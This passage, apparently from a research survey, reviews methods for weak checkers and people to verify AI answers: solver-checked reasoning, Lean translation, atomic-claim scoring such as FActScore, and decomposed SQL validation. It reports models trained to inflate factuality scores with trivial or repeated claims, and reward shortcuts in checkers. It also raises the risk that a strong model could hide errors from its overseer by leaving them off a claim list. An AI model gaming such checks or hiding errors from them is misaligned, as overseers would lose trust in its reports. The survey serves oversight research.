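A less visible problem is that a proof can rely on unstated background knowledge. The Einstein proof depends on Ulm being in Germany, which the evidence does not mention. The proof shows only the label "claim span follows from evidence span", with no source for the geography. Entailment trees also had missing premises like this one, and the natural-logic format has no place for the model to state it.

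*TabVer* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) extended the method to tables and arithmetic. Its main example is a claim that in 2018 Ortegal, a district in northern Spain, had three municipalities and more than 12,000 people. TabVer generates a question about each important part of the claim, and a language model answers it by copying figures from the table and calculating with them. In this example, the model counts four municipalities and adds their populations to get 12,238. "Four" excludes "three", so the relation between them is alternation. The total falls within "more than 12,000", so the relation there is forward entailment.

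The order of the steps now matters. If the municipalities come first, the running verdict becomes "refuted", and the forward entailment then changes it to "not enough information". If the population comes first, the final verdict is "refuted". TabVer avoids this by splitting the claim in two, proving each part separately, and treating the whole claim as refuted if either part is.

With 64 training examples, TabVer got 71.4% of verdicts right on claims about Wikipedia tables, compared with 68.0% for a classifier built on the same language model and 61.7% for always guessing "refuted". A reader can redo the arithmetic with a calculator, but in a sample of 160 claims, TabVer chose the right operation only 76% of the time, and only 46% when the claim called for counting. When Aly and Vlachos took claims that TabVer had correctly judged to be supported and added 1 to a number in each, it still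 called 36% of them supported.

### Steps checked by a solver

A logic solver can handle many of the combinations that defeat natural logic, including "neither ... nor". Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, use one to check a model's reasoning as the model writes it. Each step has to contain:

- premises, which come from the problem or from earlier conclusions;
- an explanation, which states any background knowledge the step needs, such as "a father is a parent";
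- a conclusion.

The Einstein step would have to state that Ulm is in Germany, and that someone born in a city was born in the country containing it. A second model, GPT-4o mini, translates the step into SMT-LIB, a formal language for solvers. The solver, Z3, then checks whether the premises and explanation could all be true while the conclusion is false. If they couldn't, the conclusion follows from them.

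If a step scores too low, LogicTrack sends the model feedback on what went wrong and prompts it to try again. After two failed attempts, LogicTrack keeps the best version and moves on, so a finished rationale can contain steps that never passed. Steps that the solver can neither prove nor refute get partial credit.

When a step passes the solver, its formal conclusion follows from its formal premises. The solver can't catch a false premise, such as a wrong date in the Curie argument. LogicTrack leaves that to GPT-4o mini, which checks whether the premises come from the problem and whether any added background knowledge is acceptable. But the model is instructed to be lenient and to flag only direct and unambiguous conflicts.

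Hu and colleagues tested seven small or lightweight models on eight sets of reasoning problems, including logic puzzles, science questions and tax law. All were well behind the best models available in late 2026. The first two columns of figures show percentages of all problems, before and after adding LogicTrack. The last two, calculated from the published averages, show how many steps passed with LogicTrack in rationales for right and wrong answers.

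| Model | Right answers | Right, with every step verified | Steps verified in right answers | Steps verified in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0 → 81.1 | 19.4 → 27.3 | 46% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.7 → 78.5 | 21.5 → 46.6 | 82% | 77% |
| GPT-5 nano | 68.5 → 70.4 | 26.1 → 39.7 | 77% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 → 56.8 | 9.2 → 32.8 | 83% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6 → 52.8 | 18.4 → 29.8 | 76% | 74% |
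| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3 → 70.6 | 16.3 → 35.5 | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0 → 75.1 | 23.8 → 41.4 | 74% | 70% |

Every model became at least slightly more accurate, and the share of right answers with fully verified reasoning rose a lot. But the results are much weaker as a guide to which answers to trust. A user who accepted only fully verified answers would reject 41% to 66% of the right ones, depending on the model. Steps leading to wrong answers also passed only 2 to 8 percentage points less often than steps leading to right ones.

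The gap may be small for several reasons. LogicTrack requires rewrites until a step passes, which can make both wrong and right reasoning look better. A model can also make valid deductions but stop too early and answer "uncertain" when the premises settle the question. Or the formal version of a step may not match the written one. Hu and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers had every step verified, the figure a weak overseer would most need.

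It is also unclear how much of the accuracy gain comes from the solver. On the tax questions, GPT-4o mini gained 12.9 percentage points with the solver's feedback alone and 10.7 with the premise check alone. For Llama, the premise check alone helped slightly more than the solver's feedback alone.

### Trusting the translation

The solver checks only the formal version of a step, while the person reads the English. If the two differ, a correct verdict on the formal version is little evidence about the English one. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) describes translations for Z3 that run properly and get a valid verdict even though they change a comparison, drop a requirement or reverse an implication.

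Small changes to a formal statement can be hard to see. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus, the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum. One formal version swaps the order of "there is" and "for every", so it means only that for every point, some point is at least as high. This is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. The software accepts the statement as well formed.

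The most worrying mistranslation for a checker is one that corrects an error. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FaithformBench*, using 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions. They had a language model alter each step slightly to make it invalid. Eight systems then translated the original and altered steps into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and a separate program tried to prove or refute each translation. If an invalid step became a provable statement, the translator had silently corrected it.

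In one case, the researchers made a correct step false by changing the number 45 to 51. The step began from 3^x = 5, and one translator, Kimina, translated the false version with x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

All four translators trained specifically for Lean often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, was also the most likely to correct invalid ones on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think the corrections are a side effect of training translators to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made them much less often. The test can't catch every mistranslation, since a translator that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into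 "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

A model translating a proof into Lean may fix mistakes even when told to preserve them. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system for checking students' proofs, reports 12 cases where the translator fixed a small error, such as a missing matrix transpose, because the Lean version wouldn't compile otherwise. Newer models can do this to a whole proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-6 turned a wrong written proof into a correct Lean proof. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem stated in Lean is true can rely on the Lean proof, but it gives no reason to trust the written proof.

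Hu and colleagues give no measure of how faithfully GPT-4o mini translated the steps in LogicTrack, and a checker who can't read SMT-LIB can't easily tell. One way to test a translation is to go back and forth between text and logic and look for changes in meaning. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses this approach to find which translation step failed, and repairs only that step. Someone still needs to compare the result with the original wording, because if the translator corrects an error in the original, the corrected version can stay the same through any number of further round trips.

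## Splitting answers into atomic claims and scoring each one

Claim decomposition leaves an answer in ordinary English, so it avoids the risk of a bad translation into logic. A program splits the answer into short statements, and a language model, often a small one, checks each against a source. Most systems work in five steps:

1. Split each sentence into atomic claims, with one piece of information in each.
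2. Make each claim stand alone by replacing pronouns and vague references with names.
3. Search Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score or a single verdict on the answer.

Tran, Mai and Le (2026) show in *CREDENCE* why each claim has to make sense on its own. Their example sentence gives the dates of Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize. Splitting it at "and" leaves a claim that "he" received the prize in 1921, which a checker can't judge without knowing who "he" is. One of their automatic tests checks that every name in the original sentence appears somewhere in the list of claims. It missed this problem because Einstein's name was in the other claim, and only a separate test that examined each claim individually caught it.

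A good split can show exactly where an answer goes wrong. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a summary in which airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the original interview, the expert agreed about weather and disagreed only about labour. The summary splits into four claims, and the checker should reject only the claim that experts disagree about weather.

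### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned these steps into a measure of how accurate a model's long answers are. For an answer *y*, the score is:

f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every claim *a* in A_y

A_y is the list of claims in the answer, C is the source, and the bracket is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if not. A model's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it answers.

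Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921. This gives five claims: her birthplace, the two prizes and the two dates. Only the second date is wrong, so the answer scores 80%. If the model scores 60% on another prompt and declines to answer a third, its FActScore is 70%.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the facts in the source don't conflict or overlap. The second is probably the hardest to defend. In a medical answer with 20 claims, a wrong dose lowers the score by five percentage points, the same as a wrong date for the drug's discovery.

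In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *CORE* that SAFE uses FActScore's instructions for splitting answers into claims but checks the claims against web search results instead of Wikipedia pages. It can search several times for one claim. Searching the web makes SAFE usable on subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly, but the checker then depends on what the search returns.

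Both methods need many checks. According to Tang and colleagues, the biographies used for FActScore are only 110 to 150 words long but contain 26 to 41 claims. Checking each claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgments per biography.

A user can't tell from a score of 80% whether to accept the answer. A checker could reject any answer with a failed claim, but then each added claim raises the chance that a false alarm rejects a correct answer, as with long rationales. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) instead take the harmonic mean of the checker's scores for the claims and accept the answer if it is above 0.5. A single mistaken low score is then less likely to reject a correct answer, but an answer with a false claim is also more likely to pass. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.51, so the answer passes even though the checker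 judged one claim very likely unsupported.

### Does splitting improve the verdicts?

Tang and colleagues compared checking whole sentences with checking each atomic claim separately, on datasets of mostly AI-written statements that people had labelled. Hu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with three ways of splitting, on single claims from Wikipedia and on longer ChatGPT responses. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported statements accepted and the share of unsupported statements rejected. Guessing scores 50%.

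| Study and text | Checker | Whole | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, mixed datasets | GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.6 |
| | AlignScore | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| | MiniCheck (770M parameters) | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| | SummaC-CV | 62.1 | 58.8 |
| Hu and colleagues, Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2–56.9 |
| | MiniCheck (7B parameters) | 80.0 | 71.1–76.8 |
| Hu and colleagues, ChatGPT responses | MiniCheck (7B parameters) | 56.8 | 56.3–59.0 |
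| | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 57.9–67.3 |

Tang and colleagues found that splitting answers into atomic claims didn't consistently improve accuracy and made checking two to four times as expensive. They advise against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy. They say it may still help a system find the right documents, which their main comparison didn't test because the documents were already supplied.

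Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. Splitting raises accuracy from A(k_o) on the original text to A(k_d) on the simpler parts, but it increases the noise from bad searches and bad splits from *e* to *E*. The net effect is:

A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(k_o) × (1 − e)

Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%. If splitting raises a weak checker's accuracy from 70% to 85%, the overall result improves from 66.5% to about 72%. If splitting only raises a strong checker's accuracy from 90% to 93%, the overall result falls from 85.5% to about 79%. These numbers are invented because Hu and colleagues didn't measure the noise terms. But if the explanation is right, splitting should become less useful as checkers improve.

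They found some support for it when they joined one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers into texts and split each text into a set number of claims. They measured F1, which combines the share of supported texts a checker finds with how often it is right when it calls a text supported. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

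Another of their tests is less convincing. They lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the preceding sentences, and splitting then helped slightly. But they kept the original labels, even though the added sentences could contain errors. Accuracy without splitting dropped from 80% to 55.5%, and some of that drop may reflect wrong labels.

### Correct verdicts on the parts are not always enough

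Splitting might help more if each claim came with exactly the evidence it needs. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this on 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. They split the rumours into 1,169 smaller claims. Three doctoral students shared the work of labelling each claim true, false or unverified and marking the sentences that justified the verdict. Only 300 claims were judged by more than one student. Qwen3-14B, a language model, then decided whether each rumour was true or false. The results are F1 scores averaged over the two verdicts.

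| What the model saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Claims with the students' verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Claims with the students' verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Matched evidence helped when the model saw error-prone verdicts that Qwen3-14B had produced itself. F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence, compared with 0.434 with all the evidence repeated for each claim. Matched evidence did not help when the model saw no verdicts. On a larger set of claims from many subject areas, with no verdicts or matched evidence, splitting reduced F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

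The 0.627 is perhaps the most worrying result, because the model had a human verdict on every part and its balanced accuracy on whole rumours was still only 66%. One possible reason is that the evidence came only from articles published within about two days of the event, so some parts were still unverified. The model may also have combined the verdicts badly.

### What splitting drops and adds

The claims themselves also depend on who splits the answer. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims.

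*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) found that changing only the splitting method changed the FActScore of the same AI-written biographies. The method that split most finely produced an average of 42 claims per biography that the text actually made, and the coarsest produced 20. Someone comparing two models' scores could therefore mistake a difference in splitting for a difference in accuracy.

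Their example is the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was really an English mathematician, philosopher and engineer. The FActScore formula gives very different results for splits like theirs:

| Split | Claims about Babbage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | 50% |
| Two claims dropped | Mathematician; philosopher | 100% |
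| One claim added | The complete list, plus engineer | 60% |
| Too coarse | French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0% |

Dropping a claim is probably a worse error for oversight than adding one, because a checker can't reject a false claim that it never sees. If the strong model splits its own answer, it could get errors past the checker by leaving them off the list. Adding a true claim raises the score, while adding a false one can lead the checker to reject a correct answer.

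Hu and colleagues found that different instructions for splitting text into claims lead to different errors. FActScore's instructions are to extract the smallest possible facts, which often produces redundant or vague ones. From a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter, FActScore produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out what it is a factor in. VeriScore, a later method, extracts only verifiable claims, and it omitted everything in the passage about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

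Some of these errors can be fixed. When Hu and colleagues had a model check FActScore-style splits for mistakes and revise them, GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT responses rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, only slightly better than the 65.3% it got without splitting.

### Fitting the claims to the checker

Splitting an answer into the smallest possible facts isn't always best for the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) measured how confident several small checkers were about claims of different sizes. With the same search method, one checker was most confident about single facts and another about claims containing four facts.

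They then trained a small program to decide when to keep splitting. Its reward was the change in the checker's confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities the checker gave to "true" and "false". On claims from Perplexity AI containing two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points. On ChatGPT claims, confidence rose but accuracy did not improve overall. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, the program did worse than all four existing splitting methods. With web-style retrieval of passages, for instance, its accuracy was 65%, against 81% to 89% for the others.

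The program may simply have made the checker more likely to accept claims. That would help where most claims are true and hurt where most are false, and later results fit this explanation. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, ran the same method on long Bing Chat responses. The method split each response into fewer than two claims on average, and the checker accepted 94% of the supported responses but rejected only 8% of the unsupported ones.

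Magomere and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter splitter with a broader reward. The reward was based on correct formatting, whether the claims helped the checker reach the right verdict, and whether a larger model judged them clear, complete and faithful to the text. Averaged over six test sets, the checker's F1 was 71.8% with this splitter and 65.5% with FActScore-style splitting, and the new splitter produced about a third as many claims. The researchers didn't test the checker on unsplit answers, so the result shows that better splitting helps the checker, but not whether splitting is better than leaving the answer whole.

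On the Bing Chat responses, balanced accuracy with the new splitter was 55.5%, barely better than guessing. These methods are still weak at deciding whether a long answer as a whole is right, even if they can help locate errors in it.

### A checker that writes its own rationale

Another option is to leave the claim whole and make the checker reason before it gives a verdict. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to judge whether a document supports a claim, with a short rationale in a fixed place before the verdict. GPT-4o mini wrote the training rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct label.

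ThinknCheck scored 78.1% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, the collection of datasets that Tang and colleagues assembled. A version trained to give only a verdict scored 57.5%. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version, which doesn't write a rationale, scored 77.4%.

The 20-point gap probably overstates how much the rationale helped. Tang and colleagues had already trained smaller verdict-only checkers that scored about 73% to 75% on an earlier version of the benchmark. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, Rao and colleagues' verdict-only version scored 21.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the missing rationale wasn't its only problem. The training examples also came from the benchmark's own development set, so the main result is weaker evidence of how well ThinknCheck handles unfamiliar material. On SciFact, ThinknCheck scored 64.7%.

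Prompting the original model to think step by step, without training it to do so, lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%. After training, verdicts were most accurate when rationales were of medium length. ThinknCheck accepted claims too readily after very short rationales and rejected them too readily after very long ones, although harder claims may also have led it to write more.

The checker generated these rationales itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether a strong model's rationale would help a weak checker. It does suggest that a small checker's ability depends partly on the method it was trained to use.

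### Inflated scores

A model can raise its FActScore without becoming more accurate. If the Curie answer added five trivially true claims, such as that she was a person, that she existed and that she was alive in 1903, its score would rise from 80% to 90%, even though the date would still be wrong. Repeating a true claim in different words also raises the score.

Jiang and colleagues trained two models, Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2 from 2019, to exploit this by writing biographies made up of obvious facts or repetition. The table shows the scores before and after applying Core, their proposed fix.

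| Biographies | FActScore | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 stating obvious facts looks far more accurate than Mistral writing normally if FActScore is the only measure. SAFE had the same weakness. Its score for Mistral rose from 61.7% to 84.8% when Mistral wrote obvious facts.

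After an answer is split into claims, Core selects which ones the checker will judge. For each claim, a model estimates the probability *p* that it is true given only something obvious, such as "Curie is a person". The claim's weight is −log *p*, so an almost certain claim with *p* = 0.95 has a weight of about 0.05, and a surprising one with *p* = 0.01 has a weight of about 4.6. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another and at least a minimum share follow from the original text.

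Core should discard the five fillers from the Curie answer. It should also discard "won the Nobel Prize in Physics", because the claim that she won it in 1903 already implies it, and the undated chemistry claim for the same reason. This leaves three claims, her birthplace and the two dated prizes, so the score is 2/3, or 67%.

The repair depends on models correctly judging which claims are obvious and which claims imply others. Jiang and colleagues tested it only against the kinds of padding it was designed to catch, and they acknowledge that other tricks may work against it.

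Padding matters most when developers train a model to raise its score. The formula also rewards leaving out less certain claims. Suppose a model can make ten claims with 95% confidence and ten with 60%, and its confidence is accurate. Including all 20 gives an expected score of 77.5%. Including only the safest ten raises it to 95% but leaves out about six true claims. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers trained models to raise scores like FActScore, and another study reporting that training for factuality can conflict with completeness and relevance.

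Training other parts of the process has also produced shortcuts. Lu and colleagues' program raised the checker's confidence without reliably making it more accurate. When Rao and colleagues rewarded ThinknCheck for correct formatting and verdicts, its score fell from 78.1% to 74.2%, and it began to accept claims because they reused words from the document. When Magomere and colleagues rewarded their splitter only for formatting and the checker's success, it produced fewer, larger claims, and F1 on ChatGPT responses fell below the untrained model's.

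### True claims in a misleading answer

An answer can mislead even if the split is faithful and every verdict is correct. Suppose an answer says that nine out of ten patients recovered after taking a drug, but leaves out that nine out of ten also recovered on a placebo. Its claims are all true, so it scores 100%, but most readers would conclude that the drug works. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, and not recall, how much of the relevant information the answer includes. Leaving out the placebo result therefore doesn't lower the score.

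Splitting can also remove the false part of a sentence. "Curie won a second Nobel Prize because she had already won one" contains two true claims, that she won a first prize and that she won a second, but the "because" linking them is false. Hu and colleagues list missing logical relationships, such as causes, comparisons and contrasts, among the errors that splitting introduces.

Magomere and colleagues try to prevent this by having their splitter identify such relationships before it writes the claims. The claim about Curie would then keep its "because", and the checker could look for evidence of a causal link. The combined claim is harder to judge than either half, so splitting helps less.

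It also doesn't help with the drug answer, where the missing fact was never in the text. Most of the false claims that Ought's judges accepted had the same problem. To notice the gap, a checker has to know that a drug trial needs a comparison group, and then look for its results.

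## People checking the parts of a claim and the parts of a database query

Most checkers in research on atomic claims are programs, so that research provides little evidence about how well people would do with the same parts. Two experiments gave people an AI system's work either whole or in parts. In one, online participants judged factual claims less accurately as the researchers added structure. In the other, students checking AI-written database queries caught far more errors when they worked through the parts.

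### Ten claims and an adviser that was right on seven

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) asked 233 people recruited online to judge ten compound claims as true or false. One claim, about the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services, splits into three sub-facts: the agreement is a treaty, its purpose is to bring services into the multilateral trading system, and every member of the organization is a party to it.

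The adviser was a fact-checking system called ProgramFC. GPT-3.5 split each claim into sub-facts, and a smaller model, Flan-T5, judged each sub-fact against Wikipedia documents found by a keyword search. The system combined these verdicts into its advice. The advice was right on seven of the ten claims, close to the system's 68% accuracy on the 1,127 claims from which the researchers drew the ten.

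One researcher inspected the splits for a sample of 40 claims, and they kept 15 whose sub-facts were the right ones to check. The final ten claims came from those 15. Participants therefore never had to deal with a bad split, but users of a live system would.

Everyone first answered from the documents, then saw the system's advice and gave a final answer. The four groups, each with 54 to 62 people, differed in how much of the work they saw and did:

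1. The advice-only group read all the documents on one page and judged the claim as a whole. They then saw only the system's verdict on the claim.
2. The steps-shown group did the same, but with the advice they also saw the three sub-facts and the system's verdict on each.
3. The step-judging group judged each sub-fact themselves, using its own three documents, before they saw the system's verdicts beside their own.
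4. The document-rating group also rated how useful each document was for its sub-fact. He and colleagues hoped that this would make people read more carefully.

The table shows the percentage of correct final answers. All columns except the last are averages of the published results for individual claims.

| Group | True claims | False claims | Advice right (7 claims) | Advice wrong (3 claims) | All claims |
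|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 75 | 66 | 86 | 34 | 71 |
| Steps shown | 69 | 65 | 86 | 24 | 67 |
| Step-judging | 63 | 69 | 80 | 34 | 66 |
| Document-rating | 66 | 57 | 74 | 32 | 62 |

Someone who accepted all the advice without reading anything would have scored 70%. Only the advice-only group did that well.

Showing people the system's verdicts on the sub-facts seems to have made its mistakes more persuasive. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI adviser. The adviser combined one assessment based on photos with another based on specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people who could see both followed the advice more often, even though it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments disagree made no difference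 to people's decisions.

Judging the sub-facts, by contrast, made people slightly better at rejecting false claims but much worse at accepting true ones. This is to be expected when people have three chances to find something doubtful instead of one.

One claim accounts for most of the step-judging group's lower accuracy. The claim was that Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief, served in the US Navy from 1943 to 1947 and took part in the 1944 Anzio invasion with a naval supply force. It was true and the system judged every sub-fact correctly, but the documents didn't contain enough evidence to settle one of them. Accuracy on this claim was 80% with advice alone and 50% in the step-judging group. Excluding this claim shrinks the overall gap between the groups from 4.6 percentage points to 1.8.

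People may have treated missing evidence as a reason to reject the claim. Another claim, which was false, also had a sub-fact that the documents couldn't settle. The same doubt would have led people to the right answer there, and accuracy fell by only three points. Doing the steps can't fully explain the drop on the Haynes claim, because the group shown the steps also did worse on it, at 63%.

### When the advice was wrong

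He and colleagues conclude that working step by step can help when the AI's advice is misleading, but their results for the three claims with wrong advice only weakly support this.

| Claim | Truth | Advice | Advice only | Steps shown | Step-judging | Document-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Orient Express company's new name and later business | True | False | 33.3% | 15.0% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
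| A moth's discovery, range and size | False | True | 9.3% | 8.3% | 25.8% | 24.6% |
| The Travelling Church's migration to the west | False | True | 59.3% | 50.0% | 62.9% | 43.9% |
| Average | | | 34.0% | 24.4% | 34.4% | 32.2% |

Compared with advice alone, judging the sub-facts raised accuracy on the moth claim by about 17 points and lowered it on the Orient Express claim by about 19. The moth claim was false, so finding one false sub-fact was enough to reject it. The Orient Express claim was true, but the system was wrong about two of its three sub-facts, so people had to disagree with the system on both to be sure the claim was true.

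The study also found no advantage for step-by-step work in how often people kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. The average was 73% with advice alone, 65% in the step-judging group, 47% in the steps-shown group and 46% in the document-rating group.

Judging sub-facts looks better when compared with the steps-shown group. Both groups saw the system's verdicts on the sub-facts before giving a final answer, but people who had first judged the sub-facts themselves averaged 34% on the misleading claims, while the steps-shown group averaged 24%. Judging the sub-facts first may therefore protect people against persuasive but wrong steps. However, three claims are too few to support a stronger conclusion, and a designer could avoid the same harm by not showing the system's verdicts.

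### People who judged the sub-facts well

Participants in the two groups that judged sub-facts got 73% of them right on average. If a person's three judgments on a claim were independent, all three would be right 39% of the time.

He and colleagues then split these participants into two halves by their accuracy on sub-facts. The more accurate half got 70% of the claims right, and the less accurate half got 58%. They take this as evidence that working step by step is effective when people consider the steps carefully enough.

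But skill at judging sub-facts wasn't randomly assigned. People who read carefully or weigh evidence well will probably do better on both the sub-facts and the whole claims, even if the steps themselves don't help. The half who judged sub-facts better also only matched the advice-only group's 71% average, which included that group's weaker members.

When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the better half switched to the advice 59% of the time, compared with 41% for the worse half. But they had no clear advantage in resisting wrong advice, where one would hope to see it. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the two halves kept their answer about equally often (56% and 55%).

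The document-rating group is the closest the study comes to a randomised test of whether greater care improves accuracy, and its results suggest that it does not. These participants judged sub-facts less accurately than the step-judging group, had the lowest accuracy on whole claims, and reported the highest mental load. They may have read the documents more closely, but the extra work seems to have left them less able to use what they read.

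### Cutting a database query into blocks

When someone asks a language model a question about a company's data, the model often writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The query can run and return plausible figures but answer a slightly different question. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) reports a study of 20 people who knew SQL. Those who had a model write their queries finished about 31% faster than those who wrote their own. Their estimated accuracy was 18 points lower, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real.

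A system can help by explaining the query step by step in plain language and letting the user edit the explanation. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) reports accuracy 17% to 20% higher with these edits than three strong models achieved without them. But the steps follow the query as the model wrote it, so a convoluted query can still produce steps that are hard to judge.

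*Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2027) describes DecoVal, which looks for a version of a database query that is easier to check. DecoVal cuts a query into smaller queries, called blocks, and gives each a sub-question. The checker receives the block's SQL, its sub-question, and a description of the tables and earlier results that the block uses. DecoVal rejects the whole query if the checker rejects any block.

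Their running example asks for the average yearly revenue from small orders of certain parts, where "small" means less than 20% of the average quantity for that part. DecoVal turns the query into four blocks:

1. Find the parts with the right brand and container.
2. For a given part, calculate 20% of its average order quantity.
3. Find the orders of eligible parts that fall below their part's threshold.
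4. Calculate the revenue per year from those orders.

Suppose the model's query doesn't match the average to the part, so it compares every order with 20% of the average for all parts. In the full query, this looks like a sensible threshold. The error is easier to see in block 2, because the sub-question is about the threshold for a given part, but the SQL doesn't take a part as input.

### Why correct blocks make a correct query

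DecoVal can reorder a query's joins and move filters before or after joins, but only when this keeps the query's result the same. It then cuts the rearranged query into blocks. Replacing each reference to a block with that block's SQL gives a query that returns the same rows as the original, including duplicates, on every database that obeys the stated rules. The proof assumes that the query's conditions always give the same result for the same data and never cause runtime errors. DecoVal also automatically checks the SQL it shows to the checker.

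This process also preserves the query's mistakes. That is essential because DecoVal could otherwise silently correct an error before the checker sees it, as some Lean translators do.

Zhang, Roy and Yang then prove that the original query *q* correctly answers the question *Q* if three conditions hold:

- The blocks recompose to *q*.
- Each block does what its sub-question asks, assuming that its inputs are as described.
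- The sub-questions fit together. This means that the description of each input matches the sub-question of the block that produces it, that any other facts given to the checker follow from the database's rules or earlier sub-questions, and that the final block's sub-question is *Q* itself.

The proof assumes that every block is correct and that the sub-questions fit together. Blocks that use only the original tables then answer their sub-questions. Blocks that use those results therefore receive the inputs described to them, so they answer their sub-questions too. This continues until the final block, which answers *Q*. Since the blocks together are equivalent to *q*, *q* also answers *Q*. So if *q* is wrong and the sub-questions fit together, at least one block must be wrong, and a checker who judges every block correctly will find it.

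The condition about sub-questions is the weakest part of the proof, because language models write both the sub-questions and the descriptions of inputs. DecoVal hides a block's SQL from the model that writes its sub-question, so the model can't simply restate a mistake as the requirement. But the model could still write a sub-question that is too vague, and then the proof would no longer apply.

DecoVal also has to decide how large to make the blocks. For each feature of a block, such as its number of joins, it compares the value *v* with a limit *θ* that the checker should be able to handle:

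excess = max(0, *v* − *θ*) / max(*θ*, 1)

In the experiments, DecoVal multiplied the estimated chance of a correct judgment by 2^(−excess) for each feature. If the limit is two joins, a block with four joins has an excess of 1, which halves the estimate. Two blocks with two joins each have no penalty for joins. The estimate is also higher for blocks that compute something recognisable, such as the list of eligible parts. DecoVal multiplies the estimates for all the blocks together, takes off about 0.1% for each judgment, and chooses the decomposition with the highest result. Zhang, Roy and Yang based the limits on earlier research on SQL errors and their own judgment, without measuring individual checkers.

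### What the students caught

Zhang, Roy and Yang tested DecoVal with 20 volunteers from the 218 students they invited, all of whom had taken a database course. The volunteers worked under supervision without access to a language model. Each checked the query for one question whole and the query for another in blocks, with the formats swapped for half the students.

Both questions were about enrolment at a university. One asked for the most popular subject in each engineering department in a given term, including ties. One wrong query looked up each department's highest enrolment over all terms, and another listed only one subject when several tied. For the other question, one wrong query tested its categories in an order that meant no subject could be labelled "high enrolment", and another rounded down the average.

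| | Whole query | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries rejected | 4 of 11 (36%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Correct queries accepted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Median time on wrong queries | 8.1 minutes | 15.5 minutes |
| Median time on correct queries | 15.8 minutes | 11.8 minutes |

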